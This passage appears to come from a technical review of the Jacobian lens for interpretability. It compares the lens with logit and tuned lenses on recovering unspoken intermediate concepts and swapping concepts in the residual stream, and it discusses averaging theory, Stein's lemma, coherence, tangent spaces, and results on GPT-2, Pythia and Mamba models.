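*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports that the published code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them as the formula does, and that it excludes the first 16 positions and the last one. In a 128-token prompt, 111 positions remain, and each can affect 56 of them on average, counting itself. The code's matrix is therefore 56 times the average in the formula.

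This common factor doesn't affect the readout, because the final normalization removes it. But it matters a great deal if we use J_l to predict the size of a change in the logits. The code's version gives the effect summed over the rest of the passage, while the formula's version gives the average effect on a later position. In the formula's version, the identity term, which is the direct path, has a weight of only 1/56. To predict the effect on the next token alone, we need to average over only the pairs with t′ = t.

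### Finding unspoken intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-lens finds concepts that a model uses to reach an answer but never writes down. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" at middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the lens's top rank in that order as depth increased.

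A systematic comparison used six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept: two-step factual questions, associations, translation between languages, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. Each lens read the stream at one chosen position and was scored by how highly it ranked the concept at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and associations, and large on the others. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the reading position was a full stop or a line break, where the likely next token is unrelated to the concept.

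On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens already showed "red" 38% of the way through the network. It had learned to predict the output, so it skipped the intermediate step. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens's readouts were noisy and mostly meaningless, like those of the logit lens. In the last few layers, all three lenses converged on the next token.

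It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, with a larger KL divergence from the model's output than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since they want to find intermediate concepts. A simpler explanation may be that the lens leaves out the constant term of the first-order approximation, which the relation maps above needed to give any sensible answer. The constant cancels when we compare two runs, so a map without one can still predict changes in the output well even if it predicts the output itself poorly.

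### Swapping one concept for another

Interventions are closer to our question than readouts because they change the stream. In the simplest one, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model two-step factual questions and removed the stream's component along the vector for the intermediate concept. This changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, when the vector came from the J-lens as when it came from either of the other two lenses.

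They also swapped concepts. Let v_s be the lens vector of the concept in use, such as "spider", and v_t that of a replacement, such as "ant". The method finds the coefficients c_s and c_t that best express the stream as a combination of the two vectors, exchanges them, and leaves the rest of the stream alone. Written as a perturbation, this adds

(c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)

In a stream with two coordinates, if v_s = (1, 0), v_t = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), then h = 2 v_s + 1 v_t. Swapping the two coefficients changes the stream to 1 v_s + 2 v_t = (3, 2). The swap therefore adds (0, 1), which is v_t - v_s.

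Replacing "spider" with "ant" at all positions changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements of the same kind, the swap produced the right new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than those along vectors from the other lenses.

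A swap might work only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the answer "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, over different ranges of layers. Swapping intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that later layers use the concept to work out the answer.

The same vector also has similar effects in different contexts. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers for capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and 101 did so at double strength. Countries worked best, and number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the stream. This may be because, under the formula, the swap adds almost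 nothing if c_s is barely larger than c_t, and pushes in the wrong direction if c_s is smaller.

These tests show that the averaged map finds directions with the intended kind of effect, but they only record whether the top answer changed, so they don't measure how accurately the map predicts the size of the effect. Comparing W_U J_norm J_l d with the measured change in the logits on each prompt would test this more directly.

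### Changing what goes into the average

Gurnee and colleagues varied the method to see which parts matter. In the frozen-pattern variant, they left out the pattern term by blocking gradients through the queries and keys. This could increase the effect of removing a concept. The pattern term depends strongly on the particular text, so it may add mostly noise to an average. That is consistent with the success of attribution methods that use simplified gradients.

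Another variant includes only the effect on the same position and sets attention between positions to zero. A third includes only later positions. They also tried using medians instead of means. The last block sometimes adds noise to the readout, so they tried leaving it out, and their default for Sonnet 4.5 ends at the penultimate layer. They describe the results as fairly consistent across variants. However, the single-position variant was only slightly better than the logit lens at recovering concepts, so effects on later positions seem to account for much of the full lens's advantage over the logit lens.

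In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found less of a difference. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten tokens, averaged over the six kinds of prompt:

| Pairs of positions in the average | Mean count |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 18.7 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
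| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |

The "strongest" pairs here are those with the most Jacobian energy, which is the squared size of a pair's Jacobian. Most pairs evidently add noise, although the filter didn't help on two-step factual questions. All these lenses come from only 200 texts, and a larger sample might reduce the noise without a filter.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a different remedy, the J++-lens. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight resulting matrices with adjustable weights. This is a compromise between using one map for all inputs and computing a new Jacobian for every input.

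### Derivatives or regression

The tuned lens and the J-lens use the same kind of map but find very different things. The usual explanation is that the tuned lens's regression also picks up correlations. In texts where the stream contains "basketball", later layers often add related content, such as the names of teams mentioned elsewhere, and the regression attributes all of it to the "basketball" direction. The J-lens's derivative measures only what changes when that direction gets slightly stronger and everything else stays the same.

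A regression slope can differ from the derivative when inputs are correlated. Suppose the final score of a team's name is x + u, where x is the strength of "basketball" at this position and u comes from another position. If u is about 0.9x on typical text, regressing the score on x alone gives a slope of about 1.9. But adding 1 to x leaves u unchanged, so the score rises by only 1, as the derivative predicts.

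This explanation is sound, but the J-lens's Jacobians include the first-order responses of later layers, so the lens does more than read out what is already in the stream.

A lens built from correlations alone can also work better than the tuned lens suggests. Gurnee and colleagues built one, the "template lens", to handle words that consist of several tokens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that the word would naturally continue. They then averaged the stream at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for all the other words, and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance matrix of the stream, as a regression would.

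For single-token concepts, this lens did about as well as the J-lens. On one set of questions it was slightly worse at recovering concepts and somewhat better at swaps, and on another set the order was reversed. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer. But because it did well overall, relying on correlations can't fully explain the tuned lens's poor results, and the way the tuned lens is trained must also matter.

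### When the average slope is the regression slope

Each Jacobian describes only small changes around one activation, and nothing guarantees that an average of them describes the function as a whole. Yan and colleagues point to a case in which it does. Suppose the stream has one coordinate h, with probability density p, and the output is f(h). Integration by parts gives

mean of f′(h) = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = -∫ f(h) p′(h) dh

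provided f(h) p(h) goes to zero at both ends. If h has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then p′(h) = -(h - μ) p(h) / σ², so

mean of f′(h) = mean of f(h)(h - μ) / σ² = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)

The last expression is the slope of the least-squares line. The same calculation with many coordinates gives

mean of J = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

which is the matrix that a linear regression would find. This result is known as Stein's lemma. For Gaussian activations, the average of purely local slopes is the best global linear fit, however nonlinear f is.

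Yan and colleagues then identify two sources of error. The first is curvature: even the best linear fit W* leaves a mean squared error of

mean of ‖f(h) - mean of f - W*(h - μ)‖²

The second arises when the activations aren't Gaussian, and the average Jacobian differs from W*. The difference is

W* - mean of J = mean of (f(h) - mean of f) r(h)ᵀ

where r(h) measures how far the slope of log p departs from that of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink towards the output, which fits the noisy readouts in early layers.

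Yan and colleagues, who describe their work as in progress, get the total by adding the first error to the squared size of this matrix difference. This is correct only if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. In general, errors count for more in directions where the activations vary more. The second term should be the mean of ‖Δ(h - μ)‖², where Δ is the matrix difference.

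A larger gap in the argument is that the final stream isn't a function of h alone, because it also depends on other positions. In the basketball example, the regression slope is 1.9 and the average derivative is 1 even if x and u are Gaussian. Stein's lemma makes the two equal only if the rest of the context doesn't vary systematically with h, which is implausible for text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they use the lemma to motivate their template lens.

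The average slope and the regression slope can also differ greatly when the activations aren't Gaussian. Suppose the output is tanh(h), an S-shaped function that runs from -1 to 1, and half the activations lie close to -3 and half close to 3. The slope of tanh is about 0.01 at both points, so the average slope is about 0.01, but the regression slope is 0.33. If the activations were Gaussian with the same variance, both would be 0.25.

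Whether we should use the average slope or the regression depends on the size of the perturbation. A small push at -3 changes the output by 0.01 per unit, as the average slope predicts. Replacing -3 with 3 changes it by 0.33 per unit, as the regression predicts. Janiak and colleagues found stable regions with a similar shape, so an averaged Jacobian may understate the effect of replacing one concept with another. That could explain why relation maps can need a β above 1.

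### What survives the average

Ostrow and colleagues reject the Gaussian argument because a few coordinates of real activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also point out that an average of matrices can be unlike any of them. For example, rotating a vector 90 degrees left or right preserves its length, but the average of the two rotations is the zero matrix. In four open models, they found that the singular values of the mean Jacobian differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians.

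Their own explanation concerns which directions survive. For a perturbation v of length 1, they split the length of the average response into three factors:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a(v) is the average length of the response at a later position. The lag coherence ρ_τ is 1 if the response is the same at all later positions, and lower if it varies. The context coherence ρ_c is 1 if different texts give the same response. So the lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay the same across positions and texts.

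Suppose that, at every later position, v causes the response (1, 0) in half of all texts and (0, 1) in the other half. Each response has length 1 and stays the same across positions, so the magnitude and the lag coherence are both 1. The average response across texts is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the context coherence is 0.71. If the two responses were (1, 0) and (-1, 0), they would average to zero. The context coherence would then be zero, and the lens would show no effect from v, although v strongly affects every text.

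To test this, Ostrow and colleagues took the directions that the mean Jacobian amplifies most and measured the three factors on new text. All three declined steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest, and the directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. A decline is guaranteed only for the product of the factors, and only on the texts used to compute the average. Magnitude alone doesn't distinguish the lens directions, because the directions in which the activations vary most (the top principal components) also had large magnitudes. In Qwen3-14B, they matched the lens directions after the first five.

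The theory also fits an odd result from Gurnee and colleagues. When they approximated a stream vector with a few lens vectors, the approximation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance, yet swaps along those lens vectors changed the model's answers. A direction can strongly and consistently affect the output even if activations vary little along it.

Context coherence is the important factor for predicting perturbations. If every text gives a response of length 1 and the context coherence is ρ, the average response has length ρ. Using that average as the prediction leaves a mean squared error of 1 - ρ², which is 19% of the squared response at ρ = 0.9, about half at 0.71, and 91% at 0.3. One matrix is therefore a good substitute for each prompt's Jacobian only for highly coherent directions.

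### Directions that ordinary text doesn't use

The activations a model produces on real text fill only a small part of the residual stream's space. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) split the space around each activation into tangent directions, which lead to other activations the model could produce, and normal directions, which lead away from all of them. They tested two ways of removing the normal part, using the same six kinds of prompt in Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B.

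First, they removed it from the activation and applied the ordinary J-lens to the rest. In Qwen, this recovered intermediate concepts better on five kinds of prompt but made no difference on rhymes. Results for the other two models were mixed. In OLMo, the normal part alone did better than the full activation on arithmetic.

Second, they removed the normal directions from each Jacobian before averaging. The resulting lens performed substantially worse in all three models, though they had expected it to be cleaner. The tangent directions change from one activation to the next, and in the middle and late layers their contributions increasingly cancelled out in the average. Much of what the J-lens finds therefore comes from how the model responds to vectors that no text would produce.

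The lens depends on more than the model's behaviour on ordinary text, which is a problem for interpreting the readout. Mackey and colleagues prove that two smooth functions can agree on every activation that occurs in practice and still have different average Jacobians. The proof doesn't establish how large this difference can be between two trained transformers, and they stress that the normal part is informative in trained models.

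This dependence partly helps an experimenter who adds a vector to the stream, because such a vector usually has a large normal component. A Jacobian that ignored normal directions would miss that component's effect.

### Smaller models and Mamba

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, a J-lens averaged over 30 passages ranked the model's own top next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it ranked that token lower at 22 of 23 layers and one rank higher at the other. In early layers of the small model, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, compared with 1 to 43 for the logit lens at any layer. Averaging over 150 passages hardly changed the result.

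This result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because it measures next-token prediction, where the J-lens also came last in Sonnet 4.5. It doesn't test whether the lens would find intermediate concepts in GPT-2. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less to improve. A second result is harder to dismiss. The J-lens was worse at predicting the tokens up to five positions further on, although averaging over effects on later positions should help with those.

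Wang and Reid tested how well the J-lens recovers intermediate concepts in Pythia-2.8B, a small, older transformer, and it beat both the logit and tuned lenses. Swaps were much less successful, producing the requested answer on 5 of 90 two-step questions and 13 of 192 one-step questions. Part of the failure must come from the model's limited ability, since Pythia answered 19 of the 90 two-step questions correctly without any intervention.

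Their main subject was Mamba, a family of models that use a recurrent state instead of attention to carry information from token to token. These models also have a residual stream, but the J-lens recovered less from the stream than from the state. For Mamba-2, the recovery score on arithmetic was 0.46 for the stream and 0.80 for the state, where 1 means that the lens always ranks the concept first. Swapping concepts in the stream and the state at the same time gave the requested answer on 7 of 90 two-step questions, so a concept that is easy to read with the lens may still be hard to replace.

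Wang and Reid then changed the swap so that it always pushes from the old concept towards the new one. This helped when the model only had to name the new concept. The concept reached the top five tokens in 333 of 335 cases in Mamba-2, up from 114, and in 298 of 399 cases in Pythia, up from 242. But on two-step questions, the models often named the new concept instead of using it. For example, if the swap replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the right answer would be "Isaac", but the model would typically answer "Newton".

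A lens vector is by definition the direction that raises its own token's logit most on average, so a large perturbation along it may make the model output "Newton" even if later layers also use the concept to compute "Isaac". The output alone is not enough to confirm that this is the cause.
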